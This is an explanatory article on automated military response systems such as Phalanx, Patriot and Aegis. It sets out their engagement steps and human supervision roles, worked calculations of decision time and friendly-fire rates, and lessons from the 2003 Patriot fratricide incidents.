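# Automated military response systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space

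## What an automated military response is

An automated response system is a military system that, once switched on, can start a defensive action against a detected threat under rules that people set beforehand. The action may be a burst of gunfire, a missile, a jamming signal or a decoy. Armed forces built the first such systems in the mid-twentieth century and use them mainly against weapons that arrive too fast for a person to decide on each shot, such as anti-ship missiles, rockets and mortar shells. Warships carry such guns as a last defence, some tanks carry launchers that break up incoming rockets, and ground-based missile batteries such as the American Patriot protect cities and bases. A commander decides to switch the system on. How much people decide after that depends on the system and, very often, on how its crew has set it.

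An engagement is the use of a weapon or other countermeasure against one target. For example, at about 11:30 p.m. local time on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported no injuries or damage and did not name the weapon the ship used. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official said it was the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute. The ship's commander later discussed the gun's use in the Sea Control podcast episode *Red Sea Combat with CDR Brian C. Sánchez*. American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close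 To Destroyer*, and officials did not explain why this one got past the outer defences. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, retired Navy captain Carl Schuster estimates that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour, that the gun fired for two or three seconds, and that the missile broke up about four seconds before it would have reached the ship.

### The steps of an engagement

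Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that military staffs call the series of actions behind such a shot the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or "kill chain". The sequence has seven steps for a defensive system.

1. Detect. A radar sends out radio signals and picks up the echo from an object. Some systems use infrared or ultraviolet sensors instead.
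2. Track. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, the record of one object's position, speed and course.
3. Classify. The computer assigns the track to a type, such as an aircraft, a missile or a drone.
4. Judge the threat. The computer or an operator works out whether the object endangers whatever the system protects, and which of several objects is the most urgent.
5. Choose a response. The options include holding fire, jamming or deceiving the incoming weapon, and shooting at it.
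6. Act.
7. Assess the result. The sensors show whether the object is still coming, and the system stops or fires again.

Real systems compress these steps. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes three tests that the Phalanx computer applies to a track. It checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed falls within preset limits, which the crew can adjust. None of these tests establishes what the object is or who sent it. *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (The Maritime Executive, 2024) points out that CENTCOM did not say whether the Houthis had aimed at Gravely in particular. The intended target makes little difference to how a gun of this kind responds,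 because its tests depend on the object's path and speed.

Larger missile defences run more checks before firing. Many include identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft can answer to identify themselves. An aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily an enemy, and Boulanin and Verbruggen note that IFF is uncommon on last-defence guns. Crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the computer can mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Israel's Iron Dome also calculates where an incoming rocket will land, and may recommend not firing if the rocket threatens nothing of value.

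### Which steps machines took over first

In Work's account, Japanese kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first pushed the US military toward automating these steps in air defence, and fear of atomic air attack on the American homeland then sped up the work. The Semi-Automated Ground Environment (SAGE), which directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s, took in reports from radars around the edge of the country, generated tracks and highlighted the defences within range of each one. Operators then ordered the attack. Later versions could send updates directly to the forces carrying it out. In 1956 the US Navy began work on a smaller, related system for its task forces, the Naval Tactical Data System.

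Computers therefore took over tracking and bookkeeping early, while people still gave the order to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen date the beginning to a little before SAGE, with the Mark 56, a wartime design by Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They call it the first automatic air defence system and write that the operating principle is still the same, although radars and fire control have improved.

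Ship guns automated the full engagement sequence around 1980. The Soviet AK-630M entered service in 1979, the Dutch navy tested a Goalkeeper prototype the same year, and USS Coral Sea received the first Phalanx in 1980. According to an older military fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, Phalanx was new because one mount combined functions that separate systems usually performed, from search to cease-fire. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that can do all of this by itself. However, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) reports that Thales describes its own gun, Goalkeeper, in nearly the same terms, which casts some doubt on the Navy's claim. During the 1980s, Patriot and the Aegis combat system on American destroyers and cruisers brought automatic modes to longer-range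 missiles, for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators.

Armed forces still keep the order to fire for a person more often than any other step. SIPRI found 154 military systems that automated at least part of the targeting process. In 50, the software only advised an operator, who decided whether to attack, while 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Public information was not enough to classify another 31, and the remaining 24 were sensors, nearly all unarmed.

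### Human roles and operating modes

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated response. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines them in the way most later writing follows. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system engages by itself and nobody can stop it in time. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft belongs in the first group because a person picked the target, even though the pilot may be unable to call it back. US policy makes a similar distinction.

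Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisor of a fast defensive system may be unable to intervene in time to prevent a wrong engagement, and may only manage to shut the system down before the next one. Vehicle protection systems are the clearest case. The crew inside a tank can switch the system off at any time, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that a single rocket arrives far too quickly for anyone to authorise or supervise the shot. The crew is therefore on the loop over a whole patrol but out of the loop for any one rocket. The second description is the relevant one for judging whether a person could have prevented a particular mistake.

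Many systems also let the crew switch between a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each shot (in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it (on the loop). Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that last-defence guns normally run in automatic mode. For Patriot and Iron Dome, the choice depends on the threat and the situation, while Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship itself against anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot and Aegis can quickly return to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Watts and Bode collected sources that call the AK-630M "completely automatic", but its operators can stay in the loop.

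Little can therefore be inferred from a weapon's name about who decides to fire. Two navies could own the same gun, with one leaving it in automatic mode throughout a transit and the other requiring an order for every burst, and a list of equipment would not show the difference. Outsiders can seldom check how a weapon is used. Watts and Bode warn that the rules of engagement for these systems, meaning a state's orders on when its forces may use force, are uncertain from public sources, and public accounts of the Gravely engagement do not give the gun's mode. Settings can also be more complex than a choice between two modes. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observe that some weapons require the user to enter new limits for every mission, while others come with several ready-made modes. They prefer the first kind because it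 forces the user to think about which limits the mission needs.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

How independently a machine acts is separate from how intelligent it is. Once a naval mine is armed, a very simple switch sets it off with no human involved. Scharre and Horowitz use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses like this and "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules. They add that some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict from reading the code. Not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence, as the Turkish broadcaster A News noted in November 2026 after a UN conference on the subject had ended in Geneva.

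Most fielded defensive systems run on fixed rules. Their software compares sensor readings with stored criteria, which for a missile are mainly speed and path, and does not learn in service. In machine learning, a computer derives its own criteria from a large set of examples. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that armed forces had used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments, and in 2021 Work still described better AI as the next advance in weapons. Kayser and Pletsch treat Phalanx and Goalkeeper as an older class that raises fewer concerns because the gun covers a small area, its user is close by, and it reacts to simple targets in the sky. This evidence is between three and nine years old, and armed forces have kept adding AI since, so it is a better guide to systems in wide service than to the newest designs.

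An engineer can read a fixed rule and tell in advance which tracks will trigger it. With a learned rule, people can observe the inputs and outputs but have trouble following the process between them, so they cannot be sure how the system will treat something unlike its training examples. Fixed rules can still cause fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, because the system will fire on a friendly aircraft that meets every criterion just as predictably as on a missile.

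### Three meanings of "defensive"

Governments use the word "defensive" for three different acts, and one week in early 2024 had examples of each. Gravely's gun destroyed a weapon in flight. The next evening, according to The War Zone, CENTCOM announced that US forces had struck a drone control station in Yemen and ten attack drones "in self-defense", saying they were an imminent threat to ships. The United States was also preparing its response to a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and according to Lendon, the options could include strikes on Iranian assets in the region.

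Interception, a strike on the launcher and retaliation against a state require different information. To intercept an object, a system needs its speed and path. To strike a launcher, it needs the launcher's location, and someone has to find out who else is there. Retaliation requires knowing who ordered or sponsored the attack, which radar cannot detect. The supervised defences that Scharre and Horowitz surveyed only intercept. They target missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than people, although crewed aircraft have people aboard.

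The same equipment can serve more than one of the three. Israel's Trophy, a vehicle protection system, also calculates the shooter's location, which is the information needed to fire back. A ship can both intercept weapons and launch strikes on a much larger scale. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that, on one deployment, USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four missiles and launched dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian military targets. A statement that a destroyer acted in defence could refer to the interceptions or the strikes.

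### How many states have such systems

Published counts of countries with these systems differ widely because they define the systems differently. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with human-supervised automatic modes, though their list includes states whose systems were still in development. Two years later, SIPRI's maps showed at least 89 countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defences, 63 of them with more than one type, and only 10 with vehicle protection systems. The figure of 89 is higher because SIPRI used a broader category, not because of two years of growth. The oldest model in that category that was still in use, the Soviet S-75, dates from 1957.

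The newer catalogue by Watts and Bode, from February 2021, covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. It includes only a selection of systems, so its lower total does not mean that any state gave its systems up. A companion report, *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), repeats the figure of 89. All these numbers measure ownership, not how many states run their systems in automatic mode or how often they do so.

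### The four domains

A system's domain depends on what it protects or attacks, regardless of where its launcher is. The land domain covers the defence of vehicles, bases and borders, and the sea domain covers the defence of ships. The air domain covers the defence of airspace against aircraft, missiles and drones, so it includes Patriot batteries even though they are on the ground. Aegis belongs to the sea domain when it protects its own ship and to the air domain when it protects a wider region.

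This classification groups systems that face similar risks. The Phalanx gun has a land version, Centurion, which defends bases. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Centurion can engage only incoming projectiles, while the ship-based Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats. They attribute the difference to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. The space domain covers satellites, weapons and sensors in orbit. Defence against ballistic missiles belongs to the air domain, because these missiles may pass through space but do not enter orbit.

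## Calculating the time to decide and the chance of a mistake

Whether a state should let a system fire without a new human decision depends heavily on how many seconds a person has to decide and what share of engagements will hit friendly or civilian craft. Both can be calculated with school mathematics. The results vary greatly with the surroundings, so a mode that makes sense in one week of a war may be a poor choice in the next.

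### The time left for a person

The time calculation is a subtraction:

Time for a person = warning time − time to track − time to classify − time to complete the intercept

The time to decide is the warning time minus the time needed to complete the intercept. Warning time runs from the moment a sensor can first detect the threat to the moment it would hit. The time to complete the intercept includes the defending weapon's flight and the last stretch of the threat's path, because the defence must destroy the threat some distance away. If the time to decide is zero or less, nobody can approve the shot in time, however well trained they are.

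Engineering texts give rough figures for the machine's share of the time. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, allow 10 seconds between detection and launch, while the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. Both figures are assumptions for worked examples, not measurements of a weapon in service.

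On land, a rocket grenade travelling at 300 metres a second hits a vehicle 100 metres away in a third of a second. That speed is close to the RPG-7 grenade's top speed, which Babu and Vunnam, two US Army researchers, give as 294 metres a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button after a light comes on, which leaves almost no time to look and judge, or for the countermeasure to work.

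At longer ranges, a person may have time to decide. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second takes 10 seconds to arrive from three kilometres away. *Collaborative Point Paper*, a paper on vehicle defences, describes an arrangement in which the vehicle's commander chooses the countermeasure against anti-tank missiles and other threats at medium or long range, while the system acts by itself mainly against very fast projectiles.

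### Warning time at sea

At sea, the curve of the Earth sets the warning time against a low-flying missile. Radar sees in nearly straight lines, so a missile just above the waves stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. From a height *h*, the horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away, where *R* is the Earth's radius. Air bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius. With heights in metres, the result is:

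Radar horizon in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres a second and in 31 seconds at 900. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the altitude of sea-skimming missiles as 2 to 5 metres. At 2 metres, the warning time falls to 81 seconds for the slower missile and 27 for the faster one.

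The defending weapon's flight uses up much of this time. The National Research Council says Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile, takes up to 25 seconds to reach an intercept at 6.5 kilometres. Against the slower attacker, tracking and classifying take 10 seconds, the interceptor's flight takes 25, and the attacker would need another 22 to cover the last 6.5 kilometres. That leaves about 35 seconds for a person to decide. Against the faster attacker, tracking, classifying and the interceptor's flight take 12 seconds more than is available. If the crew instead let it come to 1.5 kilometres, the interceptor would need only about six seconds of flight, and they would have some 13 seconds to decide.

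The longer a crew takes to decide, the less time it has to correct a miss. Ideally, a crew fires, checks the result and fires again if the first shot missed. The National Research Council explains that as warning time shrinks, the crew must first give up the check between shots, then the second shot, and in the worst case any shot at all. Boord and Hoffman work through an example in which a missile approaches at three times the speed of sound and comes into radar view at 56 kilometres. A defending missile that flies at the speed of sound and launches 10 seconds later meets it about 11 kilometres from the ship, 11 seconds before it would hit. If a person took another 30 seconds to decide, the missiles would meet less than 4 kilometres from the ship, with the attacker under four seconds away. Ousborne, writing in the technical journal of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory,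 called more automation essential for shortening reaction time against such missiles.

Besides automation, a navy can gain time by putting radar on aircraft. A radar at 5,000 metres has a horizon of about 300 kilometres against the same missile flying at 5 metres. If the radar is powerful enough to detect the missile that far away, warning rises from 92 seconds to more than 15 minutes at the slower missile speed, and from 31 seconds to more than five minutes at the faster one. A navy that says it has no time for human decisions may lack time partly because it has too few airborne radars.

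The subtraction also gives the most time a crew could have, and real crews lose some of it. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. According to Station HYPO, a naval history blog, a lookout saw the first launch two minutes before impact but took it for a distant object on the surface. With a minute left, the officer in charge had the ship's Phalanx gun put on standby. A later report of an incoming missile did not reach him before the missile struck.

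### Warning time in the air and in space

Short-range ballistic missiles can leave a crew more time to decide than their reputation suggests. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. Bertuccelli allows 20 seconds for detecting the launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. If the interceptor's flight and the safety margin take another 30 seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, a three-minute missile flight leaves the crew 110 seconds, nearly twice the 60 seconds in Bertuccelli's slowest case. A seven-minute flight leaves almost six minutes.

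This result depends on someone detecting the launch. According to Bertuccelli, aircraft and other outside sensors generally help with that. A battery cut off from them would get its first warning later. If that warning came a minute before impact, the same subtraction would show that the battery had 10 seconds too little time. The National Research Council estimates that the last part of such a missile's flight, after it re-enters the atmosphere, lasts 10 to 40 seconds.

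A missile's height can affect warning time more than its speed. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, from an air chiefs' conference, considers the 3M22, a Russian missile that may cruise at 20,000 metres. A radar could detect it from 582 kilometres away, which gives three minutes and 32 seconds of warning. That is nearly seven times the warning for the sea-skimmer flying at 900 metres a second, although the 3M22 in this example flies about three times as fast.

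The time available to decide varies more in space than in any other domain. An interceptor fired from the ground can reach a satellite in low orbit within minutes. Janes' *India successfully tests anti-satellite missile system* reports that the missile in India's 2019 test destroyed a satellite about 300 kilometres away less than three minutes after launch. If it took one minute to detect such a launch and work out which satellite was in danger, less than two minutes would remain to decide and to move the satellite out of the way. An attack on a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, would leave hours to respond.

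An approach by another satellite is slower. *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Hathaway, Babin and Gensler, 2025) cites a Chinese simulation in which 99 satellites approached almost 1,400 Starlink internet satellites within 12 hours. Operators would have time to confer, but they would have to judge the approaching satellite's purpose. Close approaches are common in peacetime. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) lists several from the preceding year, including American surveillance satellites that flew near three Chinese ones.

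Jamming gives no warning. A radio signal crosses 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the first sign is usually that a receiver has stopped working properly. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes the jamming of satellite navigation receivers on the ground as rampant. Jamming destroys nothing and its direct effect ends when the jammer stops. A receiver can therefore switch frequencies automatically while people take their time over anything more forceful, even though by the subtraction this should be the strongest case for automation in space. Samson and Brett found that states have used only non-destructive methods against space systems in active conflicts, so the three-minute case has so far come up only in tests.

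### What a saturation attack changes

These calculations all assume a single threat. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each engagement and threats arrive every 4 seconds. In the first minute, 15 threats arrive and the operator approves six engagements, leaving nine to be approved. The delay between a threat's arrival and approval to engage it is 10 seconds for the first threat and 16 for the second, and it grows by six seconds with each threat after that.

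If every threat leaves the operator 35 seconds, as the slower missile at sea did, the fifth approval comes with one second to spare. The sixth would take 40 seconds, which is too long. An operator who drops expired tracks and moves on to newer ones can still approve only six a minute, so over a long raid three threats in five go unanswered. With any one of these threats alone, the operator would have had 25 seconds to spare. If all the threats appeared together, which Boord and Hoffman call a simultaneous raid, the operator could approve only three in time.

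Adding operators or approving tracks in groups could shorten the queue while keeping people involved. Three operators could handle 18 approvals a minute if they never worked on the same track, though dividing the tracks between them also takes time. One operator could approve a whole group at once, such as everything approaching fast from one direction during the next two minutes. That takes 10 seconds however large the group is, but the operator no longer examines each track. Automatic mode goes further, since the crew approves a kind of target before any has appeared.

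Queues can also form in automatic mode, because launchers usually fire one missile at a time. In Boord and Hoffman's example, shots are five seconds apart. A launcher firing 12 times a minute could not keep up with 15 arrivals a minute, even with no human in the process. The National Research Council gives an interval of three seconds for the Rolling Airframe Missile, another ship defence. This would be fast enough for that arrival rate if nearly every shot hit.

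The saturation argument therefore applies only to raids above a certain size, and five threats would have been too few in this case. A commander who keeps a system in automatic mode in case of a large raid also accepts the risks of that mode every day there isn't one.

### How many engagements hit friends

Those risks depend on how many friendly and civilian craft are nearby. A system might engage 99% of hostile tracks (its detection rate) and mistakenly engage 0.1% of friendly ones (its false alarm rate). If it observes 10 hostile tracks and 10,000 friendly ones, it engages an average of 9.9 hostile tracks and 10 friendly ones, so about half of its engagements are mistakes. If the same system observes 10 hostile tracks and only 100 friendly ones, it engages an average of 0.1 friendly tracks, and the share of mistakes falls to 1%.

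In general, the share of engagements that hit friends is:

(friendly tracks × false alarm rate) ÷ (friendly tracks × false alarm rate + hostile tracks × detection rate)

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. In these examples, every engagement is a hit and civilian craft count as friendly.

| Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of engagements that hit friends |
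|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 91% |

Better detection of enemies hardly changes the result. A tenfold cut in false alarms helps a great deal, but removing 99% of the friendly traffic helps more. A hundredfold cut in either gives the same answer in the formula, but making identification a hundred times more reliable may take decades, whereas a commander can sometimes reroute aircraft the same day.

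The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 came close to the crowded case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft over 30 days. Patriot also shot down two of those aircraft. That is one mistake in about 20,000 flights, but two in 11 engagements, or 18%.

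How safe a weapon looks can depend on which of the two rates an official quotes. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, defended the system by saying that 99.8% of flights had not been engaged. His own figures, two losses in 15,800 flights, give 99.99%. Neither percentage measures the chance that the next shot will hit an enemy.

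The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to this war. The crews faced only nine missiles in a month, about one every three days, while many friendly aircraft were flying nearby. The board recommended more operator control and repairs to identification friend or foe. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, to reduce the friendly traffic in front of the batteries.

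The Defense Science Board (1996) reported that no aircraft were lost to friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's air force posed so little threat that commanders could hold ground and ship defences "weapons tight", meaning that crews could fire only at aircraft they had positively identified as hostile. Shortly afterwards, friendly fire exceeded 30% in some US military tests in which missile batteries and fighters shared the same airspace. The board did not take that figure literally, because nobody had practised the arrangement enough, but the tests suggest that sharing airspace in this way can carry a serious risk of friendly fire.

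A military can only partly clear the area around its systems. Air corridors restrict its own pilots, and a warship in an international strait cannot order away the airliners overhead.

### Where to set the firing threshold

Every automated response system needs a threshold for how much evidence must point to an enemy before it fires. With a lower threshold, fewer missiles get through but more friendly forces are hit, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect. Better identification improves this tradeoff, but no threshold setting eliminates it.

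If lives lost were the only consideration, the right threshold would follow from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile. Holding fire costs *p* × (deaths if a missile gets through) on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*) × (deaths if the track is a friend). Firing costs less when:

*p* > deaths from a wrong shot ÷ (deaths from a wrong shot + deaths from a missed missile)

Bertuccelli suggests that a missile that gets through could kill thousands of people, while wrongly destroying a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With values of 1,000 and 10 deaths, the formula's threshold for firing is a 1% chance that the track is an enemy, so a crew that accepted those values would shoot at a track that was 98% likely to be friendly.

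The answer reverses if the unknown aircraft could be an airliner instead of a fighter. In 1988, a year after the attack on Stark, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. If failing to stop a missile kills 37 people, as on Stark, and a mistaken shot kills 290, firing makes sense only when the probability that the track is a missile is above 89%. Crews do not know these numbers in advance. A missile might sink the whole ship, and an unknown track might be a fighter with one person in it. The threshold must reflect what kinds of craft are likely to be nearby, and a setting meant for defending a city against chemical warheads would be reckless under an air route.

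The best setting also depends on the amount of friendly traffic, so it can change when an airport closes, even if the enemy and the weapon stay the same. In the earlier example of 10 hostile and 10,000 friendly tracks, suppose that a stricter setting lowers detection from 99% to 90% and false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01%. On average, the defence now misses one missile instead of 0.1 and hits one friend instead of 10. The stricter setting saves lives unless a missed missile kills more than ten times as many people as a wrong shot. With only 100 friendly tracks, the same change spares 0.09 of a friend and lets through 0.9 more missiles, so it saves lives only if a wrong shot kills more than ten times as many people as a missed missile.

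The Defense Science Board's 1996 report plotted this trade-off as a set of curves. At one extreme, forces never fire, suffer no fratricide and take heavy losses from the enemy. At the other, they fire at everything and kill many of their own. Total casualties are lowest between the two, usually where some fratricide still occurs. The board therefore concluded that a force that tried to eliminate fratricide completely would generally lose more people overall. This applies only to a force under real attack. In the 1991 war, there was hardly any threat from the air, so strict rules had few drawbacks for the ground-based defences.

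Strict rules did limit which fighters could take part in that battle. American pilots could fire only if the target gave no friendly IFF reply, there was a positive sign that it was hostile, and another source, such as a radar aircraft, confirmed this. The F-18 lacked the equipment to meet these conditions, so it was excluded. According to the board, this may have prompted the largest single investment in identification at the time, more than $200 million to fit IFF interrogators to 450 F-18s. Better equipment lets a commander loosen the rules without hitting more friendly forces, so some of the benefit may show up as fewer losses to the enemy instead of less fratricide.

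Crews may not adjust their thresholds the way the theory recommends. Bertuccelli noticed that Patriot crews kept using automatic mode even though false targets had appeared on their displays, and that they seemed neither to demand more evidence nor to lose trust in the system. He speculated that crews may have considered the loss of an aircraft minor compared with thousands of civilian deaths, or may have misunderstood how reliable their equipment was. If crews understood and accepted the risk, their commanders need to revise the weight given to each kind of mistake, but if crews misunderstood it, better training and displays would help.

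### Errors that come together

The false alarm sum gives a correct average if its rates are correct, but it doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. One fault often affects many tracks at once, so an average of ten mistakes among 10,000 friendly tracks doesn't mean that each aircraft runs a small, independent risk. Two problems in the Iraq war extended beyond a single aircraft. The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that the military IFF system in use over Iraq had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Register (2004) quotes a CBS report that Patriot operators in the same war saw false targets generated by the system itself and wondered which targets were real.

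Suppose that on 99 days out of 100 a system makes no mistakes, and on the hundredth a fault in its identification equipment makes 1,000 of 10,000 friendly tracks look hostile. The average is still 10 a day, or 0.1%. But the mistakes now all happen on one day, when the crew needs to notice that something is wrong with the whole picture. Checking tracks one by one would be slow and might only repeat the error.

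Double checks are also less effective when their errors are correlated. If two independent tests each mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one once in 1,000 times, both will do so once in a million. If both rely on the same broken transponder, the second test adds nothing and the rate stays at one in 1,000. A person who confirms the computer's classification on a display fed by the same radar may also add nothing.

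The chance of a false alarm also depends on how many times an aircraft is observed and whether the errors are independent. The board estimated that Patriot's 60 or so firing units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, because many units could see the same flight many times. If each look carried an independent 0.1% risk of a false alarm, an aircraft observed 100 times would have almost a 10% chance of at least one. If the risk came entirely from a dead transponder, 100 looks would be no more dangerous than one. A false alarm rate therefore means little without a unit, such as per look, per flight or per day, and some account of what causes the errors. In the example of the faulty hundredth day, a two-week trial would most likely record no mistakes.

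## What the supervising person can and cannot do

Armed forces usually rely on a supervising person to notice faults like these. Engineers and commanders largely determine whether that person can, because they decide before a threat appears how much the software does by itself, at which points it waits for a person, and what the display shows. The histories of Patriot and Aegis show that the human role is part of a system's design.

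*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a student paper from the US Naval War College, reports that in the late 1960s the Pentagon considered merging the projects that became Patriot and Aegis. The Navy later put a deliberate stop before an Aegis launch and expects the ship's captain to decide whether to launch. The Army ran Patriot in automatic mode with fairly junior crews in Iraq in 2003.

Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley had more than 35 years of contact with the system, much of it as a US Army engineering psychologist. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the firing rules came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly.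 *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) adds that the designers paid little attention to which tasks automation left for the operators, or whether people could do them.

### Six points of control

A person can exercise control at six points, from the design of the system to the moment someone switches it off.

| Point of control | Time available | Information needed | Authority needed |
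|---|---|---|---|
| Design and target types | Years | How threats and friendly craft appear to the sensors | The state buying the system, and its engineers |
| Area and hours of operation | Hours to weeks | Likely threats, air routes, friendly flights | Commanders and planners |
| Switching on | Minutes to hours | Current threat and traffic | Commander of the ship, battery or vehicle |
| Approving each shot | Seconds to minutes | What this track is, preferably from a second source | An officer or operator who may order fire |
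| Stopping a shot | Seconds or less | A reason to doubt this engagement | An operator who need not ask a superior |
| Switching off | Seconds to minutes | Signs that the whole system is at fault | Someone who may leave the unit undefended |

Design decisions affect every later engagement, but the people who make them know least about where the system will fire. A British inquiry that Bode and Watts cite found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered the many models available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria would have excluded more friendly aircraft, but they could also have excluded a real missile that flew slightly slower than expected or came from an unusual angle.

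Aegis crews can adapt the system to a region by writing "doctrine statements", if-then rules about a track's position, course, speed, altitude and IFF reply. They should revise these rules when the ship moves to another area, which takes intelligence about local threats and an understanding of how the rules combine. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that many of their doubts about automatic operation came from not understanding how the rules interact. A captain can also disable the missile launchers with a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch while keeping the radar and computers running.

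The supervising person may have time to approve a shot but lack the authority to do so. After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this procedure is often too slow against ballistic missiles. No more missiles came, so it was never tested.

Stopping a shot is harder still. Bode and Watts found reported response times of around six seconds, from detection to engagement, for many close-in systems in automatic mode, including Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. For the larger Russian S-400, which can engage up to 36 targets at once, the reported figure was nine to ten seconds. Six seconds is enough to press a button but leaves very little time to identify a track. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, which gives them a few more seconds. Switching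 the system off comes too late to stop the current shot, but it is the only one of the last three points that deals with a fault affecting many tracks.

### Boredom, lost skill and unwarranted trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files on the 2003 losses, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching crews train and operate.

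The boredom was itself a problem, because people find it very hard to stay alert for long periods in which nothing unusual happens, and automation gives them less to do while adding status indicators to watch. The panic came from lost skill. Operators who no longer run engagements themselves are slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over, because they first have to work out what is going on. The Army made this worse by moving people to other jobs before they became proficient.

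Trust in the system had also grown beyond what its record justified. The Army regarded Patriot as a success in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. Army investigators criticised the training for its "rote drills". Crews learned to fire quickly and trust the computer, with very little practice at questioning whether it had identified a target correctly.

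Two accidents with no comparison group are weak evidence for a general rule, and an investigator who starts from an accident will nearly always find causes for it. Hawley's case is stronger because he described the same problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the accidents. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of mistake that crews will make, but not when or how often.

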